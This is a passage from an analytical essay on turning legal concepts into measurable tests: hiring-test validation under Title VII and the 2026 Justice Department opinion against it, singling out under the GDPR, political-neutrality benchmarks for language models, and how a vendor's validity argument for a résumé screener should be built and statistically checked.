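| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well | A test of concentration for an air traffic controller |

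The construct study is the closest to what Cronbach and Meehl described. The employer must show that the test measures concentration and, as an extra step, that concentration matters in the job. The Guidelines warn that this takes a series of research studies.

The screener's career-gap rule, with its impact ratio of 0.67, would trigger the duty to validate, and the employer would struggle with all three kinds of validation study. A criterion-related study would compare the work of employees with and without long gaps, but the rule has kept out everyone with a gap of more than a year, so there is nobody to compare unless the employer hired some before adopting the rule. A content study would not work because a career gap is not a sample of anyone's work. For a construct study, the employer could argue that gaps indicate outdated skills, but it would need evidence that they do and that outdated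 skills hurt performance. A short skills test would be much easier to validate because it resembles the job.

The Guidelines set no minimum correlation for a criterion-related study, though they generally expect statistical significance. In a study of 100 employees, a correlation of 0.20 between test scores and job performance is just significant. If both follow bell curves, applicants who score above average have a 56 percent chance of being above-average workers, compared with 44 percent for those who score below average. Whether that small advantage justifies a large disparity is a value judgment.

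The Guidelines don't accept a vendor's reputation, sales literature or customer testimonials as evidence that a test is valid. Employers may use a vendor's validity study if it meets the same standards and covers a similar job. They may also avoid the need for a study by changing the procedure until the adverse impact disappears. This option is central to the Justice Department's objection.

### How a paper mill's study failed

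*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* shows how closely a court may examine such a study. The company ran a paper mill in North Carolina and gave applicants for skilled jobs two tests of general ability. Four months before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a criterion-related study, which managers then carried out without supervision. They had supervisors rank 105 employees in ten job groups against their coworkers, and compared the rankings with the employees' test scores.

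The trial court accepted the study. The Supreme Court rejected it in 1975, judging it by an earlier version of the guidelines. Besides the vagueness of the supervisors' rankings, the court found these faults:

- One of the tests had two supposedly interchangeable forms, but in four groups of jobs only one of the forms correlated significantly with the rankings. In two groups neither did.
- The other test correlated significantly with the rankings in only three of the eight career ladders for which the company used it.
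- Most of the employees studied were near the top of their ladders, while the company used the tests to fill jobs at the bottom.
- The study covered experienced white workers, but many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white.

The first two faults raise doubts about reliability, and the last two are failures of external validity. The judges checked much the same inferences that Kane later asked evaluators to write down, though they didn't use all of these terms.

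The tests may have been better than the uneven correlations suggest, because the groups averaged only about ten people. In a group that small, a test with a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about one time in eight. But the company had to show that the tests were valid, and its study was too small to do so.

### The case against the validation duty

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered a request from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Its response, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the Guidelines violate both the Constitution and Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The Justice Department says the response helps carry out a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability.

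The argument is that nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears liability has a reason to adjust its decisions until the numbers look balanced. Adjusting them by race is disparate treatment. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had broken the law because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that the government can't pressure employers into discrimination that the Constitution bars the government itself from practicing.

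To avoid striking down the statute, the Office reads it narrowly, as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Three rules follow from this reading:

1. The employer needs only a reasonable business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are "presumptively job-related".
2. The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
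3. The claimant must also identify an alternative that works equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the claimant loses.

Under these rules, the employer with the career-gap rule could probably just say that recent experience is useful. A rejected woman could propose the skills test as an alternative, but the employer could defeat her claim by raising a reasonable doubt about the test's cost. She would need evidence about how well people with career gaps do the job, and she is unlikely to have it.

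The Office also objects to the paperwork. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, but an employer normally needs only one kind of study. The Office's own examples include the average and spread of the scores, which any analyst would calculate, and a full description of how the employer measured job performance, which would have exposed the weakness of Albemarle's rankings. The complaint is fairer for a small firm with no psychologist on staff, since one popular guide to the rules is 192 pages long. That difficulty is a good reason to shorten the list, but it does little to justify presuming that tests are job related.

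The presumption is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which Duke Power lost over requirements of this kind. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That suspicion is reasonable, but the ruling did not depend on intent. The 1991 statute also places a burden of proof on employers, and a presumption in their favor would largely shift it back to the claimant.

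### The critics' reply

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a rebuttal published on July 1 by a group of former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs. The former leaders point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that doesn't mention motive. They object that the Office relies heavily on a concurring opinion in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting-rights case about the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts. They also say the Office gives no evidence that the established reading pushes employers to decide by race.

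CBS News reported that former lawyers from the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division also rejected the opinion. One of them was Regan Rush, a former section chief, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

The critics are right that there is little evidence of pressure, but the pressure is plausible. A minimum impact ratio would give the résumé screener's employer a reason to reject more men, and validation is expensive enough to make that tempting. However, a validation study also lets an employer lawfully resist the pressure, because the employer can keep a test despite the disparity if the study shows that it predicts good work. The Office would relieve the pressure by letting employers keep their tests without a study. That would protect useless tests along with good ones, and nobody would learn which tests predict good work.

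The former officials call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated hiring systems for unjustified barriers, and they fear that the opinion will encourage employers to use untested software. An automated screener may combine hundreds of features that no one chose for their connection to the job, so there is less reason to presume that it is job related than there is for an aptitude test, which has a known purpose and a research literature.

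### What remains in force

Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. The second view is closer to how the executive branch usually treats the Office's opinions, and another agency has already acted on this one. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that federal hiring procedures be job related and based on sound job analysis. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The government therefore still holds its own hiring to a stricter standard than the opinion would require of a private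 company.

The opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind the courts. Rejected applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws, as Husch Blackwell points out. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) also advises employers that they can still be liable, and predicts that defendants will use the opinion's arguments in court. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, because a different statute covers it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing can no longer find a problem before a claimant does.

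Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the EEOC is working on two rules to rescind the Guidelines. One would withdraw the interpretive parts, and the other would end the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect different groups. The commission sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the Guidelines remain formally in effect.

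Withdrawing the interpretive parts would change less than it seems to. The EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it issue binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The validation standards have mattered because courts chose to give them weight, as the Supreme Court did with the earlier version in *Albemarle*. After a rescission, a court could still consult them or turn to psychologists' professional standards.

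The loss of records could do more damage. Employers that stop recording applicants' race and sex can't calculate an impact ratio directly, and an auditor who infers race from names or addresses may get it wrong. A claimant would then have trouble showing the disparity that requires the employer to justify its test.

### Europe's code for the most capable models

The AI Act requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the possibility of large-scale harm. The Act doesn't define what makes an evaluation valid. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly addresses this by calling for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

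Suppose a developer uses 300 questions about laboratory work to test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Internal validity means the result is right for the test itself. The developer could support this by using enough questions, keeping them out of the training data, and repeating the test with different prompts. For external validity, the developer would document how answering questions differs from helping someone in a real laboratory. Reproducibility means another team using the same data and code under the same conditions would get consistent results.

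The code also asks developers to draw out a model's full abilities, so that weak prompts don't make it look safe. The vendor of a résumé screener could exploit weak testing too, since vendors and developers both have an interest in a test that finds nothing.

None of the three terms directly covers construct validity. Questions about laboratory work could give consistent results under many conditions and still measure textbook knowledge more than the ability to guide an amateur. A reviewer could raise this problem under external validity, but the code would be clearer if it asked developers to define the ability they are testing and justify their choice of test.

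Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs, but a developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the code alone would not bring a fine, because these powers enforce the Act, but a poor evaluation would count as evidence that a developer had broken the Act.

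The nearest US counterpart is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Under item MEASURE 2.5, an organization shows that a system is "valid and reliable" and documents how far its performance can generalize beyond the conditions in which it was developed. NIST defines validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The framework's companion playbook goes further than the European code in one respect by suggesting that organizations document construct validity as well as internal and external validity.

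### What triggers each duty, and who checks

| | Uniform Guidelines | EU code of practice | MEASURE 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A hiring procedure has an adverse impact | A model poses systemic risk | An organization chooses to follow the framework |
| What must be valid | The procedure, as a measure of fitness for the job | The developer's evaluations of the model | The system, for its intended use |
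| Evidence | A criterion-related, content or construct study | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Tests of validity and reliability, with documented limits |
| Who checks | An agency or court, usually after a complaint | The Commission's AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators | Nobody, unless a customer or another law requires it |

American law requires employers to show that a test is valid only after it has caused a disparity. This focuses effort on those tests, but worthless tests that cause no disparity can go unchecked. An employer who chose among 10,000 applicants by tossing a coin would almost certainly have no adverse impact, and would never need to show that the coin predicts good work. The requirement also comes late, after the test has rejected people.

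The European trigger applies before anyone suffers harm, but it depends on the model rather than its use. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. That threshold covers the largest models however people use them, but not a small model that screens a million résumés.

The Albemarle case and the code also differ in who checks the evidence. Judges reviewed Albemarle's study because employees sued, and the employees' lawyers had a strong incentive to look for faults. Under the code, developers send their evaluation results to the AI Office and generally bring in independent evaluators. They may skip independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if no qualified evaluator is available. Outside evaluators know more about AI than most judges do, but the people a model might harm have no role in the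 process comparable to that of the workers who challenged Albemarle's tests.

A résumé screener built on a large model and sold in the United States and Europe could fall under both regimes. The model's developer would have to defend its tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, and an American employer might have to show that the screener predicts good work. Neither the Guidelines nor the code would require the vendor to show that its 98 percent score measures discrimination.

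## Do other legal terms fare better than discrimination?

Discrimination may be unusually hard to measure, since its legal meaning depends on the facts of each case and people disagree about what equality requires. By comparison, "singling out", a term from European data protection law, now has a mathematical definition, and theorems show which techniques satisfy it. Political neutrality, which US agencies must require of the language models they buy, has several competing measures but no agreed definition.

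### What it means to single someone out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. A hospital that makes its records truly anonymous can therefore share them freely. The regulation's preamble lists "singling out" as one means of identifying a person but doesn't define it. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body on data protection, gave an example in which four time-stamped locations were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a data set without names.

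Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, turned the phrase into a test of anonymization techniques. A journal published a revised version in 2020. The test has five steps:

1. A data set has n rows, one per person, and the people are independent random draws from a population.
2. The publisher applies the technique and releases the result, such as a table, a map or some statistics.
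3. An attacker who has seen only the release writes a description of a person.
4. The description isolates someone if it matches exactly one row of the original data.
5. The technique fails if the attacker can do this much more often than someone who has not seen the release and uses an equally specific description.

The last step is necessary because guessing works surprisingly well. In a data set of 365 random Americans, the description "born on March 15" matches exactly one person about 37 percent of the time. If a description fits a share w of the population, the chance that it isolates someone is

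n × w × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹

With n = 365 and w = 1/365, this gives 0.37. No technique could prevent isolation altogether, because the guess can succeed even if the publisher releases nothing.

But a flat limit of 37 percent would be a bad test, because a publisher who released one patient's complete record one time in five would pass it. Cohen and Nissim therefore make the baseline depend on how rare the description is. Their example is a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on March 15. If one American in a million fits that description, a guesser would isolate someone in the group of 365 only 0.04 percent of the time. An attacker who succeeded 10 percent of the time would do about 270 times better than chance, and must have learned something from the release.

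### k-anonymity fails the test and differential privacy passes

A table is k-anonymous if every row looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Publishers usually achieve this by replacing exact values with ranges, such as "age 30 to 39". They keep the ranges as narrow as they can so that the table stays useful, and Cohen and Nissim's attack exploits this narrowness.

Suppose a hospital publishes a table of 1,000 patients with k = 5 and 30 columns, and in each column the range shown for one group of five patients covers half the population. If the columns are independent, only about one person in a billion fits all 30 ranges. An attacker can copy those ranges and add a condition that a fifth of people meet, such as being born in the first six days of a month. The chance that exactly one of the five patients meets it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Without the table, a description this rare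 would isolate a patient only about one time in five million. A larger k barely helps, because the attacker can choose a rarer condition that keeps the chance at about 37 percent or higher.

Differential privacy limits how much a data release can depend on any one person. Changing one person's row in the dataset can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the publisher chooses. Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise to statistics.

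Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy prevents singling out by treating the attack as overfitting, in which a description fits the data much better than it fits the population. In a simplified version of the proof, the hospital swaps one patient's row for a random stranger's before making the release. The attacker's description then matches the original patient only by chance, with probability at most w. Under differential privacy, undoing the swap multiplies this probability by at most e^ε. Adding this bound over all n patients gives a probability of at most n × w × e^ε that the attacker isolates someone. For a rare description, n × w is almost exactly the baseline, so the release multiplies the attacker's chances by at most about e^ε.

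In the hospital example, with ε = 1, the attacker's chance rises from one in five million to at most about one in two million. With ε = 10, the limit is about one in 240. A vendor who says that its product uses differential privacy, but doesn't give ε, has therefore not said how strong the protection is.

These results conflict with official guidance. In 2014 the Working Party concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, and that singling out "may not" be a risk with differential privacy. The theorem contradicts the first conclusion and makes the second look too cautious. Cohen and Nissim point out that the Working Party gave no mathematical analysis. They also warn against defining privacy by what a particular technique provides, which defenders of the guidance could do by saying that singling out means whatever k-anonymity prevents. They are right, because under that definition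 nobody could show that k-anonymity had failed.

### What the theorem leaves to the courts

The formal definition assumes random data and an attacker with no outside knowledge. A technique that fails under these assumptions can't be safe against all attackers, since it can't stop even a weak one. Passing is weaker evidence of safety, because real data sets contain relatives and neighbors, whose records are not independent, and real attackers can look people up elsewhere. The definition also doesn't cover two other risks the Working Party named, linking records about the same person and inferring facts about them.

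Releases that each pass the test can also be unsafe together. A single exact count, such as the number of diabetics in a hospital, passes. But Cohen and Nissim show that if the number of exact counts released grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of people in the dataset, an attacker can isolate someone almost every time. An official who approved each count separately could therefore approve a set of releases that fails. For this reason, Cohen and Nissim present their test as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity.

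Whether data are anonymous in law also depends on who holds them. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB*, a case that followed the 2017 rescue of Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority that handles failing banks, was considering compensation for former shareholders and creditors. The Board passed their comments to a third party with codes in place of names. Europe's data protection supervisor objected that the Board had not properly informed the people who commented.

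According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them, but that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient. The Single Resolution Board's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the duty applied even if the recipient could not identify them. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that the data are personal for the recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify someone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

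Cohen and Nissim's test doesn't depend on the recipient's circumstances. The hospital's table fails the test no matter who receives it, yet it might not be personal data for a research team that can isolate a patient's row but has no reasonable way to work out who the patient is. The theorem is more relevant if the hospital posts the table online, since some of the people who download it may know the patients or hold other records about them. The theorem also gives a court good reason to reject a claim that k-anonymity makes any data set anonymous, but a court can't use it to decide whether a particular file is anonymous for a particular recipient.

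### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that set two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

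The neutrality principle also forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A score based on answers can't establish intent, just as comparing marks couldn't show why a developer chose postal codes. An accidental slant from the training text could produce a bad score without breaking this part of the rule. A developer could also comply by disclosing a slant, but that would not improve the score.

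The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) specifies what evidence agencies should request from vendors. At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters, and the results and methods of bias tests. The memo suggests pairs of prompts on political topics as one test method but sets no metric or pass mark. It expires after two years unless the Office extends it.

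The standing instructions may be better evidence of intent than any test result. But an agency that asks only for the minimum may receive no measurement of neutrality. Lawfare criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal contracts, then spent most of 2026 rewriting its own version. Its March draft required commercial efforts to comply with the principles. In June it instead proposed requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance and letting the government run unannounced tests with benchmarks it need not disclose in advance, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). A vendor could not have checked whether such a benchmark measured neutrality until after the government had used it to test the vendor's system.

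The final clause, which took effect in October, is milder. It drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and requires "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Pentagon's guidance, issued the day after the clause took effect, still applies the original principles and lets its branches adapt the contract language. Different agencies may therefore hold the same model to different definitions of neutrality.

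### Two developers' measures

There is no official metric, so the developers' own are the obvious candidates. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) appeared about a month apart and define political bias differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's politics, amplifying them, voicing personal opinions, covering one side only, or refusing without good reason | Helping one side more than the other when people with opposing views make matching requests |
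| Prompts | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Score | 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased | Share of pairs with similarly helpful answers |
| Results | Worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o; about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

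Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions would give different results for a chatbot that enthusiastically agreed with every user, left or right. Anthropic's main measure would count it as even-handed because it treats both sides the same, while OpenAI's would penalize it for amplifying each user's views. Either result is reasonable, but a federal buyer would have to decide which one fits the order. The order allows judgments that the user prompts, so it may be closer to Anthropic's definition on this point.

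OpenAI's scores are hard to interpret because even the reference answers, which its staff wrote as examples of objectivity, don't score zero. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That figure depends on how often people ask about politics. If one response in 100 were political, bias in 0.01 percent of all responses would mean bias in 1 percent of the political ones.

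Anthropic's ranking depends partly on the setup. Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any standing instructions, and it acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. An agency that connects Claude to its own software may not use them, so the 94 percent figure might not apply to the product it bought.

The choice of grader also matters. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, but that Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.55. Kappa was lower because most pairs were even-handed, which makes chance agreement common. If two graders each approve 90 percent of pairs, they will agree on 82 percent by chance. Human graders agreed on only 85 percent of pairs in a similar exercise, so the models were more consistent,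 but not necessarily more accurate.

The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair of answers when one was polite but never engaged with the request, while Claude marked the pair as uneven. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because the graders applied different standards of even-handedness.

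### Other definitions, other verdicts

Outside researchers have tried other definitions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) calls an answer neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it about equally and as much as possible. In a study with 7,434 participants and 208,152 ratings, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. Anthropic's measure had put Gemini, Grok and Claude within three points of each other. The two studies used different questions and perhaps different versions of the models, but a model can easily help both sides equally when they ask for help and still lean one way when answering an open question.

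Outsiders can test Stray's definition by asking people, but its weakness as a standard for federal purchasing is that a true answer may anger one side. If conservatives disliked an accurate statement about the climate, or liberals disliked one about crime, a model could balance approval only by being vague about the facts, which the truth-seeking principle forbids.

Older tests ask models to agree or disagree with political statements and place the models on a left-right map. A model that answered at random would land near the center and look moderate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises this possibility for the smallest models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) objects that such questionnaires contain few statements and can give different results when reworded. It instead uses thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian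 and Spanish parliaments. The motions cover far more of politics, but the test measures which parties a model agrees with, and a model that agrees with a centrist party isn't necessarily neutral.

Scores also change with the prompts and the scoring rules. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models and found that differences among prompts written for the same combination of conditions accounted for 88 percent of the variation in a measure of neutrality. The prompt's language mattered about five times as much as the model, although the study can't separate the effect of the language from that of the particular translations. On a second measure, a model used as a judge rated 14.5 percent of pairs uneven, and all 11 models did worst on the same three topics. A vendor could therefore improve its score by leaving those topics out.

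Refusals cause a similar problem. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested how models treat countries in international conflicts. In 22.3 percent of pairs, one of the Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise of the question for only one of the two countries. Leaving out such pairs and refusals substantially reduced its bias score. Rejecting the premise for only one country is arguably a clear case of bias, so a tester who drops these pairs may be discarding the best evidence of it.

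### Why singling out was easier to translate

Cohen and Nissim used their definition to prove that k-anonymity fails, although official guidance had approved it. Anyone who disputes this must find an error in the proof or propose a better definition. But GPT-5 and Claude graded Llama 4 differently, and neither company's definition is precise enough to establish which grader was wrong.

The definition of singling out also has a baseline. Anthropic's measure could get one if testers gave the grader two answers to the same prompt from the same model. Such pairs can favor a side only by chance. If the grader still called 5 percent of them uneven, 95 percent would be about the best score a neutral model could get, and the differences among the top four models would mean very little. *BiAxisBias* (2026) uses this kind of baseline in a broader bias study. Models changed their answers in 7.0 percent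 of comparisons between equivalent wordings, but also in 4.2 percent of comparisons between identical prompts, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording would have occurred without any change in wording.

The greatest difference is that the proof, under its assumptions, covers every attacker and every population, including ones nobody has tested. A neutrality score covers a sample of prompts, and no training method has been proved to make language models treat political views equally, so testers have to sample again for new topics, languages and models.

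Cohen and Nissim succeeded partly because they formalized only one way of identifying people and left the rest of what "anonymous" means to the law. A federal buyer could do the same with neutrality by testing whether a model refuses matching requests from the left and the right equally often. A model can fail this test, and the natural baseline is no difference. A model could also pass and still slant every answer it gives, so the buyer would have to present the result as evidence about refusals only.

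## What should a validity argument put to a regulator contain?

A regulator can hold vendors to similarly narrow claims by asking each for a written validity argument. The argument goes from the score to the legal conclusion one inference at a time, as Kane proposed for exams. For each inference, the vendor gives supporting evidence and says what finding would defeat the inference.

Suppose the vendor of the résumé screener removes the career-gap rule, then runs the whole product on real applications for one employer's customer service jobs, from 1,000 randomly drawn men and 1,000 randomly drawn women. The screener selects 200 of the men (20 percent) and 170 of the women (17 percent), so the impact ratio is 0.85. The vendor tells an official that the product passes the four-fifths rule and therefore complies with the ban on sex discrimination in hiring. The vendor's claim depends on seven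 links.

| Link | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The legal claim | A statute and rulings that fit the stated reading | A ruling that adopts another reading |
| The metric | A reason why the law compares these people on this outcome | A court would compare other people or another outcome |
| The sample | Random applicants whom the developers never used, and an interval that excludes unacceptable values | Tuning on the test data, or an interval that includes such values |
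| Other measures | Agreement between measures that have different sources of error | A sound measure that shows a large gap, or a sign that the ratio reflects something irrelevant |
| Transfer | A test of the whole product at the buyer's settings | Other jobs, applicants or cutoffs that change the ratio |
| The threshold | A justified limit that someone other than the vendor set | A limit that the vendor picked after seeing the result |
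| Expiry | A list of changes that end the claim, and a person who watches for them | An update that nobody retested |

### Which law, and whose reading of it?

The claim that the screener "complies with the ban" is too broad to check. A better claim would be that, under Title VII as courts have applied it since *Griggs*, a rejected woman could not show that the screener causes a disparate impact. This covers only the first step of a disparate-impact case, and doesn't address disparate treatment or whether the screener is job related.

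The vendor can support this reading with the statute and the case law, but the Office of Legal Counsel rejects it. Under the Office's narrower reading, the ratio would matter much less. In a reply summarized by Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. In Europe, the same figures would be judged against the phrase "particular disadvantage", which does not specify a threshold of 0.8.

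The official doesn't have to resolve this dispute but does need to know which side the vendor has assumed, because a Supreme Court ruling for the other side would invalidate the first link in the argument regardless of the data.

### Does the impact ratio fit the claim?

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a construct from claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly. The selection rates of future applicants for these jobs are a criterion, while the absence of discrimination is a construct, so claiming it takes much more evidence. A vendor that limits its claim to selection rates still has to show that the test covered the relevant cases and that the result will hold elsewhere, but it can skip the hardest part of the argument.

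The ratio fits the first step of a disparate-impact case well, because it compares men and women on the outcome the claimant would complain about. It would fit badly if a court counted only qualified applicants. It also leaves out anyone who never applied, so the vendor's figures would not show it if the job advertisement deterred women. Under the federal guidelines, which Watkins and colleagues reprint, a gap smaller than the four-fifths rule requires may still count if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying.

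### What 2,000 applicants can show

Another sample of 2,000 applicants would give a somewhat different ratio. To calculate the margin of error, statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, because the ratio itself can't fall below zero and its errors are lopsided. The standard error of the logarithm is

SE = √[ (1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. Here it is √(0.80/200 + 0.83/170), or 0.094. The logarithm of 0.85 is −0.163. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.347 and 0.022, and converting these back to ratios gives a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 1.02. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a simpler interval that extends equally far on both sides of the ratio. It runs from 0.69 to 1.01 in this case, which leads to the same conclusion.

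The interval includes 0.80, so the vendor has not shown that the screener meets the four-fifths rule. If the true ratio were exactly 0.80, about a quarter of samples this size would show 0.85 or higher. The interval also includes 1, so the data don't prove that women are at a disadvantage. The gap is 1.7 standard deviations, below the 1.96 that American courts often look for.

The vendor therefore passes both of the usual American tests, but only because the sample is fairly small. With the same selection rates, the gap would be statistically significant at 1,300 applicants per group. About 9,300 per group would raise the lower end of the interval above 0.80, but the gap would then exceed five standard deviations. A sample large enough to show that the screener meets the four-fifths rule would also show that it selects women less often, so the vendor has a good reason to stop at 1,000.

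An official can ask for more data. When a low ratio is based on too few people, the guidelines let agencies look at results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. It makes sense to do the same when a passing ratio is based on too few people.

The interval is also valid only if the developers did not use these applicants to adjust the screener. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that reusing test data doesn't always ruin an estimate, but it can make the margin of error much wider. If the vendor tried several cutoffs on these 2,000 people and kept the one with the best ratio, the interval of 0.71 to 1.02 is too narrow.

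### Do other measures agree?

The vendor could add the equal opportunity difference, one of the metrics in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026). This is the share of qualified people in the disadvantaged group who are selected, minus the same share for the other group. Suppose a panel of recruiters, who see neither names nor the screener's marks, judges 400 of the men and 400 of the women to be qualified. The screener selected 160 of these men and 140 of these women, so the difference is 35% − 40% = −5 percentage points. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 12 points against women to 2 points in their favor.

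This second measure points in the same direction as the ratio and is equally inconclusive. But if the panel judged well, women were as qualified as men, which makes weaker applications from women a less likely explanation for the ratio of 0.85.

The agreement between the two measures adds little evidence, because both use the same applicants and decisions, so an unlucky sample would distort both. The paired-name test is more independent because it uses different material, but it covers only names.

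### Will the result hold for other buyers?

The vendor tested the whole product on real applicants, but the result covers one employer, one kind of job and one cutoff.

A stricter cutoff alone could change the verdict. If men's and women's marks follow bell curves of the same width, a buyer who set a cutoff that only one man in 20 meets would have a ratio of 0.79.

Other jobs need their own figures. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which studies software from the vendor pymetrics, argues that when one vendor serves many employers, analysts should examine each position separately. This is right in principle, because pooling can hide a disparity, but it leaves few applicants per position. With 100 men and 100 women and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.47 to 1.52. Even if a screener treated men and women identically, the ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance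 in about a fifth of such positions. The official could ask for the ratio and interval for every position, look for positions where the ratio is low year after year, and use the pooled figure only as a supplement.

### Who chose the threshold, and when does the claim expire?

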